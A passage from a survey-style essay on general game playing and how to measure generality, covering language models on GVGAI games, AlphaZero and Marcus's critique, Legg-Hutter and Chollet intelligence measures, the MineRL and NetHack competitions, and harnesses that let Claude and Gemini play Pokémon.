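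Later work suggests that programs can learn a usable simulator for some of these games. *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games* (2020) describes a program that learns to predict the next state of each grid square from that square and those around it. Except in one game that involved chance, it played about as well as programs with the true forward model. The program did not have to discover that objects affect only their neighbours, which is true of much of VGDL, because the researchers built that assumption into the design.

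### Language models on the same games

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, adapted the games for language models and reversed what the player gets. The models receive the rules in plain English and a map made of typed characters, but no forward model. In the main test, they also get no record of earlier moves. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won about 10% of its games across 118 titles. Eight other models joined it on six games, with 25 attempts at each. The percentages of wins for the three best models and two of the older search programs were:

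| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban, human levels | Sokoban, generated levels | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
| Example tree search | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |

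Gemini 3 Flash and the search program OLETS have the same average, but OLETS did better in Aliens and Boulderdash, where enemies move quickly, while Gemini did better in Escape and Sokoban, where a player has to plan. None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the zeros in Boulderdash don't show that language models in general can't do better.

The models walked into walls an average of 137 times in a row in the episodes they lost, compared with 14 in those they won. When the researchers gave six of the models a history of the game, they found no reliable improvement after correcting for the number of comparisons, even though a model with no record of its last move may well repeat it.

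The models also get the names of objects, which the original competition withheld. A model can infer much more from a rule about a key than from a rule about object 7. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) likewise gives its models a description of the game's mechanics and a grid of object names. Sokoban and Zelda are famous, and the GVGAI versions have been public for years, so the models' training data may have included both the games and advice on how to play them. Replacing the object names with nonsense words, as the Stanford competition did, and rerunning the same tests would show how much of the score depends on the names.

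## AlphaZero and the definition of generality, 2017 to 2019

GVGAI's organisers kept human knowledge out of their contest by hiding the games. In 2017 DeepMind instead chose three of the most studied games in the world, chess, shogi and Go, and tried to leave what people had learned about them out of its program, AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that a single algorithm, starting from random play and "given no domain knowledge except the game rules", beat a leading program in each game. Whether that phrase is accurate depends on what counts as domain knowledge, which anyone defining generality also has to decide.

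### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move, which is an estimate of how promising the move is, and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program uses the network's value for it instead of playing a random game to the end.

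The search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess, so the program trains the network to match the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 400 of the 800 simulations for that turn go through it, training pushes the probability towards 50%. Training also uses the result of the game. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, training pushes that value towards 1. As the network improves, the search improves too and produces better training targets.

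DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games and another 64 to train the networks. It then played 100 games against each opponent, with one minute per move:

| Game | Practice games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
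| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero did not win by looking at more positions. In chess it examined about 80,000 a second, and Stockfish about 70 million.

AlphaZero used one method to train a separate player for each game, as DQN had for the Atari games. *Learning to Play* calls this a form of general learning from scratch, "albeit limited to three games", and notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

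### What "only the rules" covers

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that AlphaZero did use:

- The layout of the neural network matches the grid of the board.
- The search uses the rules as a perfect forward model.
- People used the rules to design the network's input and output.
- The typical number of legal moves determines how much random noise the program adds to its choices so that it explores.
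- Chess and shogi games that go on far longer than usual count as draws.

AlphaZero was given far less chess knowledge than Deep Blue, which used 8,000 features to evaluate positions. AlphaZero had no opening book, endgame tables, or built-in piece values.

But DeepMind's researchers designed the network's input and output separately for each game. The network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, called planes. Most show where each type of piece stands now and stood in the seven positions before, and others record such things as whether castling is still legal. The network's move probabilities fill another 73 planes: 56 for moves along a line, 8 for knight moves, and 9 for pawns that turn into something other than a queen. Shogi takes 362 planes in and 139 out, with two for ordinary knight moves because a shogi knight can move to at most two squares. Metagamer, Pell's program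 of 1993, had instead worked out its own representation from the rules of each new game.

### Marcus's objection and the replies

Marcus (2018) argues in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that AlphaZero and its predecessors were far from the *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, described in DeepMind's papers. He writes that what a person or a machine can do depends on experience and on built-in algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaZero had tree search, the rules, and the structure of the board built in. It also had convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point of the board, so that a pattern learned in one corner is recognisable in another.

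Marcus points out that DeepMind's Atari program had much less built in. It had no rules or tree search, only the pixels, the score and the joystick. He infers that AlphaZero's predecessors owed part of their strength at Go to their extra structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go, failed, and did not report it, but he has no evidence.

Some details in the AlphaZero paper count against Marcus's argument. For chess and shogi, the researchers tried replacing the carefully designed planes that encoded moves with a plain list of moves. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical. The network design came from Go, where a pattern means much the same anywhere on the board. It still worked for chess, though it suits the game less well because a pawn's moves depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaGo Zero had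 also exploited the symmetry of Go, whose rules don't change when the board is rotated or reflected. Marcus counts this as built-in knowledge, but AlphaZero did without it in all three games and still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go.

The forward model didn't have to be built in either. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three games while searching with a model it had learned, and it also played Atari games. It kept the tree search and the convolution, so Marcus's point about those two still applies.

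Two other replies to Marcus concern what researchers should build, and neither disputes his account of what AlphaZero contained. In a debate with Marcus in October 2017, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun said that none of the ten things Marcus wanted to build into AI systems, such as objects and causality, needed to be innate. Thomas Dietterich told Marcus that most machine learning researchers find hand-coded rules useful for engineering but don't think they contribute to a theory of general intelligence.

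Marcus is largely right about that, but built-in machinery need not be specific to a game. Tree search works in any game for which a program has a forward model, and CadiaPlayer won the Stanford competition with it. The planes for castling, however, are useless outside chess. Marcus comes closer to the attribution problem when he asks what would happen if the board changed size, or if the aim were to lose. A person could start playing at once, but somebody would have to change AlphaZero's inputs and then might have to retrain it from scratch. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* that the training and search in such programs are not specific to a game, but people still have to program each game's rules and fix the shape of the network's input and output. AlphaZero therefore could not have entered the Stanford competition.

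### AlphaZero on games written in GDL

Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, adapted AlphaZero to general game playing. They first listed its assumptions about a game. Two players with equivalent roles take turns and want opposite results, the game has a board for which somebody has designed a network, and the rules are known. They kept only the assumption that the rules are known, which also holds in the Stanford competition.

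Their program turns the GDL rules into a propositional network, the circuit of switches that some Stanford entrants used for fast simulation. The state of the whole circuit, which had between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes in the games they tested, becomes the input to a neural network. A fixed recipe builds this neural network, so nobody has to look at the game. Each layer is half the size of the one before, down to 50 units. A circuit of 1,600 nodes, for example, leads to layers of 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 units. The network then splits into a separate branch for each player, whose layers double in size until they are large enough for that player's moves. The researchers left out convolution because GDL does not specify which squares are neighbours, and programs that try to detect boards may fail.

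They tuned the settings on Connect-4 on a 6 × 8 board and tested the program on four games from past Stanford competitions. The opponent was a plain Monte Carlo tree search with random simulated games. Both programs had two seconds per move, and the first two moves were random so that the games would differ.

The best result came in Breakthrough, a two-player race across a 6 × 6 board. After 400 practice games, which took just over ten hours, the program was winning 49 or 50 games out of 50. It did much less well in Connect-4, even though its settings came from a version of that game, so tuning probably does not explain the success in Breakthrough. That success is partly due to the opponent, which used plain tree search. This method performs poorly when there are many possible moves, and Breakthrough offers about 16 per turn, compared with fewer than seven in Connect-4.

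The other two games had three players. In a version of Pac-Man, the program soon learned to play the ghosts, who only have to close in on Pac-Man. It was less convincing as Pac-Man but still ended up ahead of the tree search. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, it never overtook the tree search. Three copies of the same search tend to choose matching actions, which helps greatly in building a tower.

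The program's training would not have fitted into a Stanford match, where the start clock was typically ten minutes. Even in Breakthrough, it needed about an hour to beat the tree search comfortably. But it ran on a single ordinary computer, and Goldwaser and Thielscher argue that the format of one competition should not restrict what counts as general game playing. In Breakthrough, Babel and Pac-Man, the program did most of its learning without human help in less than half the 24 hours of study that Pell had suggested.

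The experiment shows that AlphaZero's way of learning does not depend on a person encoding each game. The opponent was a baseline rather than a champion like Sancho or WoodStock, so we can't conclude that the method would have won the competition. Later papers worked on some of the remaining limits. McEwan and Thielscher, in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, looked for ways to reuse what a program had learned on variants of the same game. Partridge and Thielscher, in *Hidden Information General Game Playing with Deep Learning and Search*, studied games in which players can't see everything.

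### A score over every possible environment

A program that learns three or four games is more general than one that learns a single game, but it is not obvious how many games would be enough, or which ones. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had proposed using all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a familiar contrast. Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

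Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by definition is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
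- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The environments can't all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Similarly, an agent that favours simple explanations should do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence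 to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

Nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on the shortest program for each environment. Finding that program would require checking what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop, and no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore proposed a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The original formula also leaves out the agent's computing time, so two agents that would choose the same actions get the same score, however long each takes to choose them.

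Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on its language. K is defined relative to a "reference machine", in effect a programming language that the evaluator has to choose. Switching machines changes every length by no more than a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians often ignore that difference, but it matters here because the length is an exponent. If chess takes 1,000 bits on one machine and 10 bits on another that has the rules built in, its weight goes from practically nothing to 1/1,024. By choosing the machine, the evaluator also chooses which games matter, much as Pell did when he wrote his generator.

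The formula does not solve the attribution problem either. It covers infinitely many environments, so no designer can prepare for all of them. But the weights add up to a finite total, so some finite list of environments accounts for 99% of that total. A designer who prepared for everything on the list could lose at most the remaining 1%. The list might be far too long for anyone to work through, but in principle an enormous "big switch" could get very close to the top score, and the formula would not distinguish it from an agent that learns.

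### Drawing games from a language

Schaul and colleagues, whose test with a learning phase and an evaluation phase came up earlier, wanted a version that somebody could run. They replaced all environments with the games that a given description language can express. They also replaced the shortest possible description with the one at hand, and added a charge for computing time:

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

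Here l(μ) is the length of the game's description, and τ(μ) is the time a computer needs to run the game once. With logarithms to base 2, a game with a 100-bit description that takes 1,024 steps to run has a complexity of 110. Doubling the running time increases the complexity by 1, the same as adding one bit to the description. If the game comes with a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts as part of the game, so chess against Deep Blue is more complex than chess against a beginner.

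The evaluator then draws games at random, with probability proportional to 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and averages the agent's results. The average needs no further weighting because simpler games are drawn more often. The evaluator can stop at any time, and the estimate gets better the longer the test runs.

Most games drawn this way would be pointless. Schaul and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the ranking of agents, because every agent fails at the impossible games and every reasonable agent learns the trivial ones, so the remaining games decide the order. They also reject the complaint that simple games count for too much, because complex games are far more numerous and together still carry substantial weight.

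A description language now serves as the reference machine, and the choice of language affects which games the test favours. By one count, tic-tac-toe takes two pages in GDL but six lines in Ludi, a more specialised language for board games, so tic-tac-toe would appear far more often in a test that used Ludi. A public language also lets entrants generate practice games at home, as they could have done with Pell's generator. Chollet later objected to all tests produced by a fixed program, because a developer who works out how the program operates may be able to solve everything it generates.

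### Equal skill, unequal preparation

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He doubts that this makes sense, because human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. He therefore defines his measure relative to a chosen range of tasks and suggests using tasks that matter to people.

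His complaint that developers can buy skill applies to OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet's remedy is to ask how far a system gets beyond what it was given. Developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before, is what remains if one treats the developer as part of the system. His formula compares this with the system's preparation. For a single task, it is roughly:

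skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three quantities are fractions of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the part that would still be missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

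One of Chollet's examples shows how a program can get every practice point right and still fail the test. The task is to label points on a line as true or false, and the practice points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The simplest rule that fits both is "positive numbers are true", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the practice points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

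Two hypothetical programs, A and B, learn the same new game, and each reaches a skill of 0.9 from the same amount of experience. A's makers built in much of what it needed, while B's makers built in very little.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Score | 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.1 |

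The two programs would rank equally in a tournament, but B scores 21 times as high as A on Chollet's measure. Preparation lowers A's score in two ways, by increasing its priors and by making less of the task difficult for it. To get an overall score, the evaluator averages over all the tasks in the chosen range, giving more weight to the more valuable ones.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, leaves the definition of intelligence open. One speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This is largely compatible with Chollet's position, since he presents his definition as a useful guide for research and not as the one true definition.

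### Can anyone measure what the developer knew?

The figures for priors in the example were made up. To get real ones, an evaluator would again need the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody can compute. Estimates are of limited help, because a working program only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Suppose an evaluator writes a 1,000-bit solution and finds that adding 400 bits to the untrained system also gives a solution. The priors then seem to be 0.6. But the true shortest lengths might be 500 and 400 bits, which makes the priors 0.2, or 1,000 and 50 bits, which makes them 0.95.

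Even exact figures could mislead. In chess, a very short program could play perfectly by applying the rules and searching the whole game tree. Shannon showed that such a program would take far too long to make even its first move, but running time does not affect a program's length. AlphaZero starts with the rules and a tree search, so by this measure it has nearly the whole solution before it trains, and what it learns from 44 million practice games counts for almost nothing. Chollet mentions computing time as a possible addition to the definition, and it accounts for most of the difficulty in games with known rules.

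The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much a developer's choice matters. A researcher who tries 1,024 settings and keeps the best one adds at most ten bits about the game, because ten yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of 1,024. Those ten bits are negligible in a solution thousands of bits long, but they may decide who wins. In Shannon's evaluation function, doubling two numbers was enough to turn a good position into a bad one.

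Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and he wants every test to list the knowledge it assumes. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, ask researchers to describe how complex their system is and benchmark makers to report any bias they know of. Such disclosure does not quantify prior knowledge, but it lets outsiders argue about the relevant facts. Marcus, for example, could make most of his case from what DeepMind had published about its own programs.

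An evaluator can also limit how much preparation helps without measuring the preparation itself. Chollet suggests letting developers train a system on a known game, then having an independent arbiter test it on new variants they have never seen. The score would depend on how much practice the system needs to reach a set level of skill in each variant. A program trained on Dota 2 might have to learn a rival game of the same kind, or at least a set of new characters. New levels of the same game would not be enough. For AlphaZero, the arbiter would also have to count any work people did to encode the variant.

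Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, takes this approach with puzzles instead of games. It has 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, most written by hand, and 200 are secret. The solver has to infer each puzzle's rule from about three worked examples. The puzzles assume only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people probably have from birth or soon after. Chollet admitted that psychologists have not settled what people know that early. He also had no figure for any puzzle's generalization difficulty, and planned to estimate it from how well people do on the puzzles.

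## Competitions that tried to forbid human knowledge: MineRL and NetHack, 2019 to 2021

MineRL, a competition held every year from 2019 to 2021, used Minecraft, one of the most popular video games in the world. The GVGAI organisers had kept their games secret from entrants, but this was impossible with a game so well known. The MineRL organisers instead announced the game and the task in advance, and forbade entrants to build what they knew about Minecraft into their programs.

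### A diamond in fifteen minutes

The task was to obtain one diamond. A program started with no items at a random place in a randomly generated world. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of the items it was carrying, and it chose an action 20 times a second for up to 15 minutes.

To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a long chain of other items. A program earns points the first time it gets each item: a log (1 point), planks (2), a stick (4), a crafting table (4), a wooden pickaxe (8), stone (16), a furnace (32), a stone pickaxe (32), iron ore (64), an iron ingot (128), an iron pickaxe (256) and the diamond (1,024). A program that gets as far as the furnace and the stone pickaxe has 99 points, and one that gets three items further has 547, so a score five times as high may reflect quite a small difference in progress.

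Each program could practise for only 8 million steps, about 110 hours of play. To make up for this, the organisers supplied about 60 million recorded frames of people playing. Learning from these recordings was the point of the competition, so MineRL tried to exclude only the human help that entrants wrote into their programs themselves.

### Why the 2019 rules were hard to police

The 2019 MineRL rules, which an entrant copied into the forum thread *Competition rules*, required programs to learn "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge". A team could reward its program for reaching unfamiliar situations, but not for approaching tree-like objects. The program could learn when to switch between skills, but the team could not write a rule that made it switch whenever it was carrying a certain item.

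In the final round, teams submitted only their training code, which the organisers ran from scratch for six days with altered actions and with surface patterns that no entrant had seen. The organisers also deleted any file large enough to contain a trained network.

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) report in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the limits on practice and training time were easy to enforce because they were numerical. To enforce the limit on domain knowledge, a committee had to read the teams' code, which took more hours than expected. Entrants also kept asking in several places what the rule meant, and there was no single full answer.

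Much of the human knowledge entered through the list of actions. All of the top nine teams shortened the list, for example by removing actions that skilled players almost never use. One team let its program turn the camera in only one dimension. The rules allowed entrants to specify actions by hand as long as the choice did not depend on what was happening in the game (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*). The organisers had changed the action labels for the final, but the new labels were still meaningful to a reader.

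Some early scores were wrong for a reason unrelated to human knowledge. According to the forum post *Announcement*, old versions of the software contained a loop that gave out rewards repeatedly, and the organisers had to rerun the top entries.

### Turning the game into meaningless numbers

For 2020 the organisers dropped the word "heavily" from the rule, according to *NeurIPS 2020*, the rules page on AIcrowd, which hosted the competition. Entrants could no longer specify any action by hand, including combinations such as "walk forward for 2 seconds". *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers also made hand-written rules of this kind very hard to write.

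In the original game, an action is a readable list of settings, such as "attack: yes" or "craft: planks", and the inventory is a readable list of counts. To hide both, the organisers trained one neural network, the encoder, to turn each list into 64 numbers, and another, the decoder, to turn those numbers back into a list. The program receives the picture and the encoded inventory. To act, it outputs 64 numbers, which the decoder translates into key presses.

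The two networks learned by making the following quantity as small as possible:

L = E<sub>y</sub>[ d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z) ] + E<sub>z</sub>[ H(f(z), X) ]

Here y is an original action or inventory, X is the set of all valid ones, and Z is the set of vectors whose 64 numbers all lie between −1 and 1. E is the average over random choices of y or z. The term d measures how much a list changes when it is encoded and then decoded, and is included so that no action gets lost. H measures how far its input lies outside the permitted range. For a shortened vector (0.5, 1.2, −1.3), the excess is 0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The last term ensures that any numbers a program outputs decode to a valid action.

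Scrambled GDL hides names but leaves the structure of the rules visible, whereas entrants here could not tell which of the 64 numbers related to logs. In the final, the organisers used a new encoding, changed the textures and some of the game's dynamics, and retrained each program from its code for four days on one graphics processor. Code that depended on the old encoding would have failed, but the pictures still looked like Minecraft.

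### What obfuscation cost

At first the restrictions seemed to cost the best team nothing. The 2020 winner scored 72.51, compared with 61.61 for the winner in 2019. But the organisers later disqualified that team for breaking the rules, without specifying which rule, as Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) mention in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*. The best remaining score was 39.55. The table uses their counts of participation:

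| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best final score under the restricted rules | 61.61 | 39.55 | 76.97 |
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Individuals | 1,115 | 707 | 468 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |

Scores further down the ranking fell more. The top nine teams averaged 31.77 in the first round of 2019 and 8.13 in the first round of 2020. In the final, the average fell from 25.84 to 16.42, or to about 8.4 without the disqualified team. Obfuscation was probably only part of the cause, because the organisers also tightened the rules on actions and shortened training from six days to four.

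The effect on participation is less clear. Twice as many teams entered in 2020, but they had fewer members and made fewer submissions, which Guss and colleagues blame partly on the pandemic. Kanervisto and colleagues thought the restrictions had narrowed the active field to people highly skilled in reinforcement learning.

### What still got through

Guss and colleagues write that obfuscation completely prevented teams from shaping actions by hand. Entrants instead used a standard algorithm, which the rules allowed, to sort the vectors human players had produced into perhaps 120 groups of similar vectors. The program then chose among the centres of the groups, which gave it a short list of actions without anyone knowing what they did. The technique would work with recordings of almost any game, so in this respect the ban pushed entrants towards more general methods.

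The ban did not stop teams from using what they knew about the order of the task. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that won in 2020 after the disqualification. It has five specialists, called ChopTree, CraftWoodenPickaxe, DigStone, CraftStonePickaxe and RandomSearch. Hard-coding a switch to DigStone once the program had a wooden pickaxe would have broken the competition's rules. The team instead chose five matching stages, divided the recorded human games into them, and trained a network to recognise which stage the program was in and so when to switch.

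The encoding hid what each action was called but not whether it had an effect, so the team could also sort actions by whether they changed the inventory. Those that did were mostly chopping, digging and crafting, and the rest were mostly movement.

This knowledge seems to have helped. The program scored 19.84 in the first round with three specialists and 39.55 in the final with all five. It still played poorly, collecting no logs in 72 of its 200 final games and never getting past iron ore.

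Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants' knowledge of Minecraft shows in the structure of their programs, and suggest also training each program on a different game. The 2021 winner of the restricted track, *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021), went part of the way towards a more general method. It found the stages itself from the delays between rewards in the human games. It treated a reward that took a long time to earn as its own stage, and merged rewards that came in quick succession into one. But the team still used different methods for stages of gathering materials and stages of crafting, a distinction that comes from knowing Minecraft.

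### The 2021 edition adds an open track

In 2021 the organisers kept the restricted competition as a "research" track and added an "intro" track for newcomers, where almost anything was allowed. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* apply the ban on domain knowledge, the obfuscation and the limit on practice only to the research track. The organisers also dropped a track they had added in 2020 for programs that learned only from the recordings.

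The best program in the intro track scored 645.55 and found a diamond in 21 of its 100 games, the first diamonds in the competition's history. Its makers designed 20 useful actions, disabled some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more detailed reward system. The runner-up scored 442.38, and its makers wrote nearly everything by hand except chopping trees.

Kanervisto and colleagues explain why combining hand-written code with learning worked well. Crafting means choosing the right action once the program has the materials, so a programmer can handle it with a single if-then statement. A learning program has trouble with crafting because the right moment comes only once per game. To chop down a tree, the program must find it and walk up to it, which is hard to program but easier to learn.

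In 2023 DreamerV3, a program from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learned to collect diamonds without any recordings of human play, though it had far more practice than MineRL allowed and used a version of the game where blocks break faster.

### NetHack lets everyone in

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game that many people consider one of the hardest video games ever made. To win, a player must get through around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and escape. Death is permanent, and each game has a new dungeon.

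The NetHack Challenge of 2021 put no limits on how entrants designed or trained their programs. It had separate prizes for the best program overall, the best that made substantial use of a neural network, the best that used none, and the best from academics or independent researchers. The organisers controlled the starting characters and dungeons, and ran each finalist for 4,096 games at a time. They ranked programs by number of wins, then by median score.

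*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places. No program won a game in over half a million attempts. The top entry, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, and its best single game scored about five times as high as the neural entry's best. A score of 5,300 is only a little better than a beginner's, and people who win average almost 7 million.

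AutoAscend's rules for food show the kind of knowledge it contained, which a learning program would have to starve many times to discover. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats the rations it has collected. If it is about to faint, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

In the organisers' online report, NetHack Challenge, both winning teams that used hand-written methods said they had meant to enter the neural track but switched because those methods scaled much better. This suggests that the result was not simply a case of NetHack experts outplaying machine learning researchers.

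Many teams tuned their programs to the score. Some kept weak characters near the top of the dungeon to kill easy monsters for points, which raises the median score but can never win the game. Others ended a game once it passed a certain score, to save time for the remaining games. This evaluation overfitting affected both kinds of program.

For *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus had AutoAscend play many games, recorded which strategy it was following at each point, and trained neural networks on the recordings. The best network beat earlier fully neural programs by 127% when it learned only from recordings and by 25% when it could also practise. Larger networks and more data were not enough to catch up with AutoAscend. Some of the improvement came from AutoAscend's hand-written rules, which the network learned from through the recordings. These results are too old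 to show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

### A ban or a separate track?

A ban is the right way to test whether a method can learn a task without being told how to do it. But the score measures that ability only if the ban works, and nobody can tell from the score whether it did. The organisers of MineRL 2020 published results with the winner in first place before they disqualified it.

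A separate track allows human knowledge, and the gap in scores between the tracks gives some idea of how much that knowledge helps. In MineRL, one team entered both tracks in 2021 and scored 645.55 in the open track and 22.97 in the restricted one. The difference can't all be attributed to knowledge of Minecraft, because the team's open entry also trained on about 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the restricted limit, and received readable inputs.

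The gap in NetHack is hard to interpret for a different reason. The tracks separated programs by technique, not by how much human knowledge went into them. The best neural entry was a hybrid that used its network only for fighting. Its makers wrote the rest by hand, including the network's input features. Even the best fully neural team designed special rewards for weak characters. Piterbarg and colleagues put the hand-written programs' lead at more than fourfold, perhaps because they left the hybrid out of the comparison. Neither figure compares programs built with human knowledge to programs built without it.

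Kanervisto and colleagues recommend running an open track beside a restricted one. They suggest larger prizes for the restricted track or an earlier deadline for the open one, to encourage teams to move to the restricted track. An open track also lets people who want to write rules by hand do so honestly. To measure how much those rules help, organisers would have to give both tracks the same inputs and the same amount of practice, which neither competition did.

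## Language models as game players, and the software around them, 2025 and 2026

Entrants in MineRL and the NetHack Challenge each built a program for one game. A large language model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT comes already trained, mostly for other purposes. It can read the rules of an unfamiliar game in plain English and immediately suggest a move. In this it resembles the general game player Pell had in mind, but it can't play a video game by itself. Someone has to write a harness that connects the model to the game, and may build knowledge of the game into that harness. Human help can also come through the model's training data, which includes what people have written about almost every well-known game.

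### What a harness does

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can't press a button, and it remembers nothing from one request to the next unless the software sends the information again. A harness therefore runs a loop:

1. It captures the screen or reads the game's memory, and passes the position to the model as text, an image or both.
2. It adds instructions, a record of recent moves and the model's own notes.
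3. The model replies with an action or calls a tool, such as a route finder.
4. The harness carries out the action and saves any new notes.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses by how they represent the game, what tools, memory and feedback they provide, and whether the model was trained further for the task. Some of these parts, such as a place to keep notes, would be useful in any game, while others fit only one. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), concludes that broad training lets models use more kinds of interface but does not remove the game-specific structure that people supply.

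### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Blue are two versions of a role-playing game from the 1990s. The player explores towns, caves and mazes, and collects creatures to win battles with. Mistakes are rarely fatal, but the game takes many hours and players easily get lost.

David Hershey of Anthropic began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. He wanted to see how Claude handles work that goes on for a very long time. Gemini Plays Pokémon was the work of Joel Zhang, an engineer with no connection to Google, as PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* points out. The two harnesses were quite different:

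| | Claude, earlier versions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshots | Screenshots with a grid drawn over them |
| Text | Data from the game's memory | Data from the game's memory, with more detailed labels |
| Map | No text map | A text map of the areas explored so far |
| Finding routes | A navigation tool | A second copy of Gemini with instructions for planning routes |
| Other help | A "Critic Claude" that checked for signs of being stuck, hints about the graphics, general advice | A further copy of Gemini for puzzles with boulders |

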